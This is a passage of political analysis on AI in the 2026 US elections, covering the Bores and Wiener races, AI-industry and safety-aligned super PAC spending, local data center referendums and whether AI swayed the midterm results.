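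Research on another issue suggests that learning a candidate's position can affect how people vote. *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior* reports randomized experiments in which Endres and Panagopoulos sent voters nonpartisan information during Kentucky's 2015 election for governor. The information covered where the candidates stood on Kynect, the state's health insurance exchange, and it appears to have changed the votes of people who disagreed with their own party's nominee on the issue. Many Kentuckians already had insurance through Kynect, however, so voters could see what they stood to lose.

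### Alex Bores

Alex Bores had most of the qualities that should make a candidate believable on AI. He was a computer engineer before he joined the New York State Assembly, and he sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. It addressed catastrophic risk, defining critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes.

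He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, an overwhelmingly Democratic part of Manhattan where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The primary was on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and by venture capitalists including Marc Andreessen, spent about $8 million against him. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

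Other AI donors spent money to defend him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports $19.26 million in spending for him and $8.15 million against him. About $13 million of the support came from Public First, a network Anthropic helps fund. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 39.1 percent to 35. The result is poor evidence about whether voters reward a candidate for taking AI risk seriously, because they had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. Nadler, for whom Lasher had worked, endorsed him, as did Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes the contest as several referendums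 at once. The field also included a former Republican lawyer campaigning against Trump, President Kennedy's grandson, and a public health expert.

The candidates also differed little on AI. Lasher had his own record on the subject, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. A voter who cared only about AI risk could reasonably have supported either.

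Bores made AI regulation a key part of his campaign, but catastrophic risk was a smaller part. His team repeatedly said they had never planned to center the campaign on AI safety, according to The Verge (2026). In his concession speech he told supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI". Nichols introduces the fight over regulation with a poll about job losses. When Lasher listed what he would protect from AI, he named children, jobs and the environment.

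Bores wrote in an op-ed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI, Gizmodo (2026) reported on the day of the primary. If he is right, taking up the issue hurt him within his own party as well as with the industry.

### Scott Wiener

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had a longer record. In 2024 he wrote SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely and to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Wiener wrote SB 53, the milder transparency law that California passed in 2025.

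This was a politically risky position in a city that depends on the technology industry. When he later launched his campaign for Pelosi's seat, Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) described him as an experienced technology legislator who had also written the state's 2018 net neutrality law.

In California, all the candidates run in one primary, and the top two go on to November whatever their party. Wiener came first in June with about 41 percent. Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat on the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi supported, came second with 28 percent. The technology entrepreneur Saikat Chakrabarti came third after spending more than $8 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Wiener beat Chan in November with the support of the network that Anthropic helps to fund.

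AI catastrophe seems to have played a small part in Wiener's congressional race. Owen reports in *LGBTQ+ candidates sweep California congressional primaries* that Wiener named AI regulation as one of several causes in his victory message after the primary. The others included affordable housing, holding the immigration enforcement agency to account, and defending immigrants and transgender people. One local consultant told the Times of San Diego that Israel might not decide the race but could become a problem for him, because some voters might fear he would equivocate on things they cared about.

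Wiener's win in San Francisco and Bores's loss in Manhattan therefore don't show that people voted for or against AI safety. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for nearly a decade and would probably have been a strong candidate even if he had never written a bill about AI. The two races do suggest that a candidate with a record on catastrophic risk can win a Democratic primary or come close, at least in wealthy, well-educated cities.

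### When the industry attacks

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now heads a technology trade group, said Leading the Future meant its campaign against Bores partly as a message to other politicians. He said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input should expect to become a target.

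Voters also see the attacks. An industry group has no reason to spend $8 million to stop a candidate it expects to do nothing, so the spending gives voters evidence of his sincerity that his own advertisements can't. Nguyen (2026) wrote that the feud had made a once-obscure assemblyman the poster child for AI safety regulation, and Brown and colleagues called him a nationally recognized cautionary tale.

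Attacks make a candidate credible on AI risk only if voters know who is paying for them and why. A group that dislikes a candidate's AI bill can attack him over something else, and voters who see the advertisement may never learn that AI was the reason. Bores gained his expertise at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency, and that job gave his opponents their best line of attack in a Democratic primary. He said he quit over the company's work for the agency, but advertisements attacked him for it anyway, even though one of Palantir's founders was funding Leading the Future.

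Nobody can tell how many votes Bores gained or lost from this. He went from obscurity to 35 percent of the vote, but his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, which could also explain his rise.

### When an AI company pays for the defense

Support from Anthropic made it harder to present Bores as the candidate standing up to the AI industry, because much of the advertising that did so depended on the industry's money. Anthropic builds the same kind of systems as OpenAI and competes with it for customers, so a suspicious voter could conclude that the two companies were fighting over which of them would write the rules.

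Lasher used this on election night, when he told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", although one of them had backed the candidate whose policies he had just promised to pursue. This made him sound at least as independent as Bores, who had written the law.

The charge of self-interest is partly unfair to Anthropic. Rogelberg reports that it gave tentative support to an amended SB 1047 and endorsed later California legislation, all of which would bind Anthropic too. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic donated to the nonprofit arm of Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's political side. Few voters will distinguish between a nonprofit, a super PAC and a chief executive's personal donation.

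Wiener had spent two years fighting technology companies over AI, yet *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), an article in the left-wing local news site 48 Hills, called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by the technology and real-estate industries. It said Big Tech money had mostly got its way in the primary. Readers who distrust all technology money care little whether a donor wants stricter or looser rules.

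Some campaigners have concluded that candidates should refuse this money altogether. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, says it aims to make AI money politically toxic. The group gets some of its own funding from people who work in the AI industry and from teachers' unions. A candidate supported by many small donations from AI researchers would be less open to attack for taking AI money than one supported by a company, since the researchers would be calling for limits on their own work.

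Refusing the money can also hurt a candidate. Without Public First and its allies, Bores would have had only his own campaign's funds to answer $8 million of attacks. A little-known candidate may need the advertising more than she needs to avoid suspicion. Wiener was already well known in his city and could probably have won without the advertising.

### Company heads who warn and keep building

The heads of AI companies seem like ideal witnesses for a candidate who warns about AI catastrophe, because they know the technology and speak against their own commercial interest when they call it dangerous. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft together warned Congress that AI is making it too easy to create biological weapons, according to a headline that ran beside Izaguirre's (2026) article *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*.

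AI executives' incentives and behavior weaken their testimony about the risk. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill would be believable because the admission hurts sales. An AI executive who calls his product powerful enough to end civilization may attract investors by convincing them that it is powerful. He also keeps building it, which makes it harder to believe that he thinks it may kill everyone.

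Executives who say they fear AI argue that if they stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead, so they would rather stay at the front and ask governments to restrain everyone. The argument is coherent and could be sincere, but voters cannot tell whether an executive who makes it is really frightened, because he would keep building either way. He could show that he is only by doing something expensive, such as halting a profitable system. OpenAI's pause in training in September was a step of that kind, though it came only after an incident.

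In August 2023, 82 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute and YouGov that they didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen. Voters who distrust the executives may still believe their warnings about AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the public despises systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He treats such warnings as an admission and a reason to be angry at the companies.

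A candidate can quote AI executives' warnings as admissions against their own interest, without treating the executives as allies. She might say that the people selling this product admit it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that she wants the government to test it. This argument works for voters who trust the executives and for those who don't. It is much weaker if the same executives are paying for her advertisements.

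### "Doomer" as an insult

People who dismiss AI risk often call those who warn about it doomers. The word suggests that the fear comes from a gloomy temperament rather than evidence, which lets critics avoid answering the argument. Calling a candidate a doomer attacks her judgment, while accusing her of taking company money attacks her honesty.

Marc Andreessen made both attacks in a 2023 essay, two years before he helped fund Leading the Future. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, whom he compared to a cult, and the bootleggers were executives who wanted regulation to shut out competitors. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, made the bootlegger accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, saying it was spreading fear to capture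 its regulators.

The comparison lets a skeptic dismiss every campaigner, calling those with no stake in the industry cranks and those with a stake profiteers. A candidate like Bores, who has years in the industry and support from an AI company, can be called both.

It is unknown whether being called a "doomer" loses a candidate votes. Most adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had some concern about human survival, so an opponent who uses the word may insult much of his own audience. The label probably works better against a candidate who predicts extinction than against one who wants companies to report accidents.

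Bores and Wiener both had some protection because their laws dealt mainly with safety plans and incident reports. But rivals could easily support the same modest rules, as Lasher did. A candidate who calls for a pause would stand out much more, though she would have to explain on television why she thinks the danger is that serious, with an opponent ready to call her a doomer.

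## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 6 November they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). On election day, voters also sided against developers in almost every local referendum on data centers, and most candidates the AI industry backed in close races lost. Many commentators concluded that voters had punished the industry. That is hard to check, because an unpopular president's party was losing seats almost everywhere.

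### The groups that spent

Leading the Future, the network that attacked Alex Bores in his New York primary, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The group says it opposes policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

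Public First wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI, because it thinks the technology could be catastrophic. Of all the groups, it comes closest to campaigning on catastrophic risk. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and that Anthropic researchers gave money to its super PACs. Public First has an arm for each party. In July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

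Two Democratic operatives formed the Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, lead a similar group called Tomorrow Together. Gage calls both groups populist, because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself, and they mostly attack candidates with ties to the industry. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors AI, spent money on Republican Senate candidates.

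Some candidates didn't fit these categories. In the race for governor of Florida, Leading the Future funded a group that supported the Republican Byron Donalds, and Public First also ran ads for him. Public First praised him for apparently opposing federal limits on state AI laws, although Leading the Future wants such limits.

### What the published totals count

News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the election, mainly because they counted different things.

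| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $29 million | Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* | Spending for or against candidates by groups that favor the industry, up to late October |
| $72.3 million | Gage, from a tracker run by the publication Transformer | The same kind of spending by AI-focused super PACs on both sides, up to 6 November: $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want regulation |
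| $79 million | Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races |
| $250 million | White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* | AI super PACs plus about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry |

More than two-thirds of the $250 million had nothing to do with AI. The $72.3 million and $79 million totals measure nearly the same thing, and probably differ in which groups they include as AI groups.

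All of these totals leave out some spending. Rouhandeh notes that nonprofits can spend on politics without appearing in election filings. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had $70 million at the start of 2026. The network had just over $20 million left after the election, so it must have used roughly $50 million or more during the year, nearly twice the Transformer tracker's total for the whole industry side. Some of the difference presumably went to nonprofit advocacy, state races and staff.

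Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) reports that outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, so even by the larger figures, AI groups accounted for only about 2 percent. They had spent most of their money by late June, when Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million, over $23 million of it on the fight over Bores. The November results can therefore be used to judge only about a third of the spending.

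### Who won and lost

The table leaves out candidates in safe seats, where Leading the Future won easily. Most results come from Gage, and the Kansas result comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All 3 lost |
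| Leading the Future | Supported Democrat Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Won |
| Public First | Supported Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All 4 won |
| Public First | Supported Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | 4 lost, Ricketts won |
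| Alliance for a Better Future | Supported Republicans Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa) and Roger Marshall (Kansas), all for the Senate | All 4 lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Republicans Jon Husted (Ohio, Senate), Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely (Arizona), and Democrat Jimmy Gomez (California) | All 5 lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Republicans Husted, Marshall, Juan Ciscomani (Arizona), Tom Barrett (Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin) and Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania) | All 6 lost |

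Gage describes the last two groups as having gone 11 for 11, but both opposed Husted, so they defeated ten people. Flint's and Buckhout's defeats are also counted twice, as losses for Leading the Future and as wins for the Guardrails Alliance. Buckhout's and Marques's defeats in November don't show that the money spent on their primaries was wasted. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout's primary, which she won, and Public First spent $960,000 on Marques's.

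Gage also writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in November, but Moskowitz's win is hard to reconcile with that. In the one race where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported.

The pattern is much clearer when the same candidates are sorted by party. The next table leaves out Wiener, whose opponent was also a Democrat.

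| Who supported the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future, which favor the industry | 1 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Public First, which wants binding rules | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Of these 16 candidates, 15 were either Democrats who won or Republicans who lost, while 11 were either Public First candidates who won or industry candidates who lost. The results therefore appear to reflect voters' views of Republicans much more than their views of AI policy.

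Public First's strategy of working in both parties may have suffered most. The Republicans it backed probably lost because they were Republicans, but the candidates it helped elect are nearly all Democrats, so support for stricter AI rules could start to look like a Democratic position.

### The South Carolina Senate race

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent in South Carolina. Reported totals range from $3.2 million, which Gage drew from federal filings, to $4.8 million in Stan's article. White counted nearly $4.1 million, including money for her primary runoff. Rouhandeh found that she had received more than three times as much from pro-industry groups as any other candidate in the country. He thought the industry backed her because it needed allies in a hostile year, since she hadn't been an outstanding champion of AI.

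Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek, Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as the president's puppet and as caring more about promoting a data center than about the cost of living. Andrews won in a state that Democrats rarely win.

The industry's money may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where pro-industry AI groups spent far less, so Graham could have lost even without the nickname. No published poll shows which explanation is right.

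### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against development on 40. Bonatesta (2026), writing for Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or expressed opposition to data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of some developments.

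The 27 measures that passed were:

- 5 full bans;
- 12 partial bans, many of them only on the largest data centers;
- 3 moratoriums of six months;
- 2 sets of zoning rules;
- 2 non-binding statements of opposition;
- 2 requirements that large projects go to a public vote;
- 1 requirement that developers who want tax breaks provide financial guarantees.

Other reports give slightly different counts. Reason wrote the day after the election that developers had won two measures, but later counts agree on one. Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), reported votes in more than 30 localities in nine states. That is consistent with Ballotpedia's count, because some towns voted on several measures and Harwood's was the only measure in North Dakota that day. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 measures in Ohio, half of the national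 total.

The measures were also not spread randomly across American towns. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) points out that residents had petitioned to put 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia knew of in September on the ballot. People collect signatures where they are already angry and organized. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio missed the ballot because its supporters didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

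Even without this selection, 40 out of 41 is less surprising than it looks, because moderate majorities in individual towns can produce a near-unanimous set of referendum results. Suppose opposition to a nearby data center follows a bell curve across towns, averaging 65 percent and falling between 57 and 73 percent in two-thirds of them. About 97 percent of towns would then have a majority opposed.

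These votes were about whether and where companies could build, not about what AI systems may do. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, for example, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

### Separating AI from the landslide

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. They also won governorships in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio, and gained a net 262 state legislative seats as of the 5 November count. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, is sympathetic to the idea that data centers mattered, but lists other reasons to expect a Democratic victory: prices were high, the war in Iran had affected the price of gas, and the president's party usually loses the midterms.

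Nine of the ten people whom the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together defeated were Republicans. If the races were independent and each of the nine had a 75 percent chance of losing anyway, all nine would have lost about 1 time in 13. With a 90 percent chance each, all nine would have lost about 2 times in 5. The races weren't independent, because a national swing affects them all, and this makes nine losses more likely. Both groups had also picked opponents who looked beatable. Gomez's defeat is the only one that a swing toward Democrats can't explain, but many things could have decided a single race.

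The best check would be to compare incumbents whom AI groups opposed with similar incumbents whom they left alone. The published results allow only a crude version:

- **Pennsylvania.** Newsweek lists four Republican House members who lost: Rob Bresnahan, Brian Fitzpatrick, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry. Tomorrow Together opposed Bresnahan, and Public First supported Mackenzie's opponent. Gage mentions no AI group in the races against Fitzpatrick and Perry, who lost too.
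- **Wisconsin.** Tomorrow Together opposed Derrick Van Orden and not Bryan Steil, and both lost, although the cryptocurrency industry spent $1.9 million to help Steil.
- **The Senate.** Susan Collins, Ashley Hinson and Ken Paxton of Texas all lost without being on either group's list.

These cases show that Republicans could lose without an AI group's opposition, but not that the opposition had no effect. They leave out incumbents who survived, and they don't show whether targeted members lost by more than untargeted ones. A researcher could compare how far targeted and untargeted districts moved toward the Democrats since 2024, but with so few targets, the result would be rough. If districts typically differ from the national swing by about 4 points, the average for ten of them would be uncertain by about 2.5 points either way (2 × 4/√10). An ordinary-sized advertising campaign probably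 has a smaller effect than that.

### Newsweek's defeated boosters

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose.

That conclusion requires knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which the article doesn't give. For example, if 100 Republicans in difficult districts included 85 boosters and 15 skeptics, and AI had no effect and half of each group lost, about 42 boosters and 8 skeptics would be defeated. Boosters would make up about 85 percent of the losers because they made up 85 percent of the group.

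The share of boosters in the party is uncertain. In the NOTUS journalist's count of members' statements, nearly 70 percent of Republicans were generally positive about AI. If the same share were boosters on Newsweek's scorecard, 10 or 11 of the 15 losers would be boosters on average, and 13 or more would be boosters by chance about 1 time in 8. This is weak evidence of an effect, and the two publications classified members differently.

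The article's figures for the Senate are weaker. It classifies 60 percent of five defeated Republican senators as boosters but names only two with booster scores, or 40 percent. One of those two, Hinson, was a House member running for the Senate. The figure reaches 60 percent only if it includes Graham, whom the article describes as a recipient of AI money, not as someone with a booster score. The analysis also came too early to include most of the seats that changed hands.

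### Voters who opposed data centers

In CBS News exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed local data centers, nationally and in every closely contested Senate state. Most of these opponents voted for Democratic candidates, so CBS News concluded that the opposition had benefited Democrats.

Opponents of data centers could have voted mostly for Democrats even if the issue changed nobody's vote. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, as they report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Suppose 100 voters include 35 Democrats, 30 independents and 35 Republicans. At those rates, about 65 of them oppose data centers. If everyone with a party votes for it and the independents split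 evenly, about 37 of those 65 vote for Democrats and 28 for Republicans. In this example, opponents favor Democrats only because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers.

The researchers argue that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. That is plausible, particularly among independents, but their survey took place in August, so it couldn't show what changed anyone's vote. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, opponents cited the environment in 28 percent of answers and quality of life, such as noise, in 15 percent.

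The best evidence against an independent AI vote is that many Republicans opposed data centers but still voted Republican. Many of them could have chosen a Democrat who agreed with them, but for most the issue didn't outweigh party loyalty.

### What the advertisements said

Candidates and parties spent much more on advertisements about data centers than the AI super PACs spent on everything. AdImpact counted $173 million during the general election, including $140 million from Democrats and $28 million from Republicans (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). More than half of that total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Climate Power's total of $311 million is higher, perhaps partly because AdImpact stopped counting before the last days of the campaign. In September, a separate analysis had already found more than 700 candidates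 running online advertisements about data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*).

Almost all of the advertisements were hostile. When Axios asked AdImpact for one that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't identify any. The Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI itself and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. It supported the Republican Roger Marshall, who lost his seat.

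The most detailed study of the advertisements' content is Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it had a reason to find that the message was popular. It searched the captions of television and radio advertisements from 1 July to 30 October, and the online advertising libraries of Meta and Google. It found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. It had found two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech in the 2020 to 2024 elections.

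Candidates most often blamed technology companies and data centers for the cost of living or accused Republicans of corruption. Mary Peltola told Alaskans that their bills were rising because of Big Tech's data centers. The corruption accusations cited technology executives' donations to Trump and the tax breaks their companies received. Sherrod Brown combined the two themes in Ohio, saying that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires to build a data center in Wood County.

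Warnings about AI's dangers were one of several minor themes in the advertisements Tech Oversight found, along with protecting children online and insurers using AI to deny health care. Tech Oversight gives no figure for how often each appeared. It searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not for "superintelligence" or "extinction", so it would probably have missed an advertisement that mentioned only a catastrophe. Such advertisements can't have been very common, though, since the groups best placed to pay for them mostly chose other subjects.

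Public First and Leading the Future together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Public First says it exists because of the danger of advanced AI, yet its strategists apparently thought other subjects would win more votes for the candidates it supported. The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did make AI the subject of their advertisements, but they attacked candidates for their ties to the industry.

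### Whether the advertisements worked

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns would not have used this one unless it worked. But campaigns also copy one another, and a message can do well in a test without changing votes. Shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and Reason reported that some candidates had started to talk about them less.

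Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse, according to figures from a post on X. Reason attributed this to both parties having turned against the projects, but campaigns' choice of where to advertise could also explain it. Tech Oversight found messaging about data centers in 86 percent of the Senate races that forecasters rated as toss-ups and in all of the toss-up races for governor, but in only about half of the House districts where Democrats were defending vulnerable members. Democrats therefore used it most in their hardest races, where a candidate would expect a lower share of the vote regardless of her advertising.

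Reason doesn't say whether "worse" means a smaller share of the vote or a smaller improvement on earlier elections. If it means a smaller improvement, the difficulty of the districts matters less, but Republicans also spent most heavily defending them. The figures are a good reason to doubt that the message was very effective, but they are too rough to show that it lost votes.

Individual races give mixed evidence too. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on advertisements about data centers, Republicans spent nothing on them, and Brown won. Aronoff cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers mattered. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott called for restrictions on data centers in late October, and Democrats still won the governorship. This could mean that agreeing with voters on data centers was not enough to remove the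 issue, but Republicans also lost a Senate seat there, so the loss may have had other causes.

### Catastrophe in the winning platforms

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who beat Mike Rogers in the Michigan Senate race, is the clearest case of a winning candidate with a position on catastrophic risk. He called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, proposals much like those in the Sanders-Casar bill. He also called AI the most important issue of the election, and the Guardrails Alliance supported him.

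El-Sayed talked about AI mainly as a matter of jobs and the cost of living, according to Curi, and attacked Rogers for benefiting from Elon Musk's spending. Democrats also won Senate seats in states much more Republican than Michigan. His victory therefore shows that a candidate can call for a ban on superintelligence and win a competitive state in a good year for his party, but not that the proposal won him votes.

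Other winners, including Wiener, had worked on AI laws without making catastrophe central to their campaigns. Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, had sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill. That law is mainly about discrimination, for example when companies use AI in hiring.

The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Governors can influence where companies build and what they pay for electricity, so these positions may soon affect the industry, whether or not they helped the candidates win.

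### How each side read the result

Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, and its leader, Brad Carson, said the group had shown its might. These claims fit the defeats of Graham, Flint and Buckhout, but they leave out the defeats of the Republicans Public First backed, one of whom lost to Moskowitz.

Leading the Future said that it was committed to several election cycles and that 2028 would show who actually cared. Before the election, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future could still gain something from the election because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, and the winners may remember the help. White describes how the cryptocurrency industry used the same approach. Its main network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite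 and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised an overall success rate of about 92 percent.

White thinks these groups have power in Congress mostly because lawmakers fear them, so losing competitive races weakens them even if they win many safe ones. Her argument also applies to Leading the Future, which hoped its campaign against Bores would discourage other politicians from writing AI laws. November's results gave politicians less reason to worry. But the industry's one clear success, against Bores, came in a primary, and most members of Congress are more likely to lose a primary than a general election.

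Writers outside these groups disagreed about how much to conclude from the results. Merchant, a critic of the AI industry, counted data centers and technology billionaires among the biggest losers of the election and wanted the opposition to go further. Reason supports data centers and called the backlash a "moral panic". It agreed that voters had punished Trump for defending them, but said it would be silly to attribute such a lopsided result to one issue. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that the election mattered for AI policy because of AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the effect of the results on current policy debates. AI was clearly important in the campaign's advertising, and the new Congress will affect AI laws, but there is much less evidence that AI changed many votes.

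### Toward 2028

All the main groups say they will spend in the next elections. Otterbein and Thompson expect AI and data centers to be more prominent in 2028, and three of the four states with the most data center advertising (Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania) are usually decisive in presidential elections. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in Congress.

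Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will also vote on data center measures in December 2026. Supporters of the statewide ban in Ohio hope to put it on the ballot in November 2027. It would prohibit data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, including most of the sites where companies train advanced AI. A Massachusetts proposal that could reach voters in November 2028 would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a permit.
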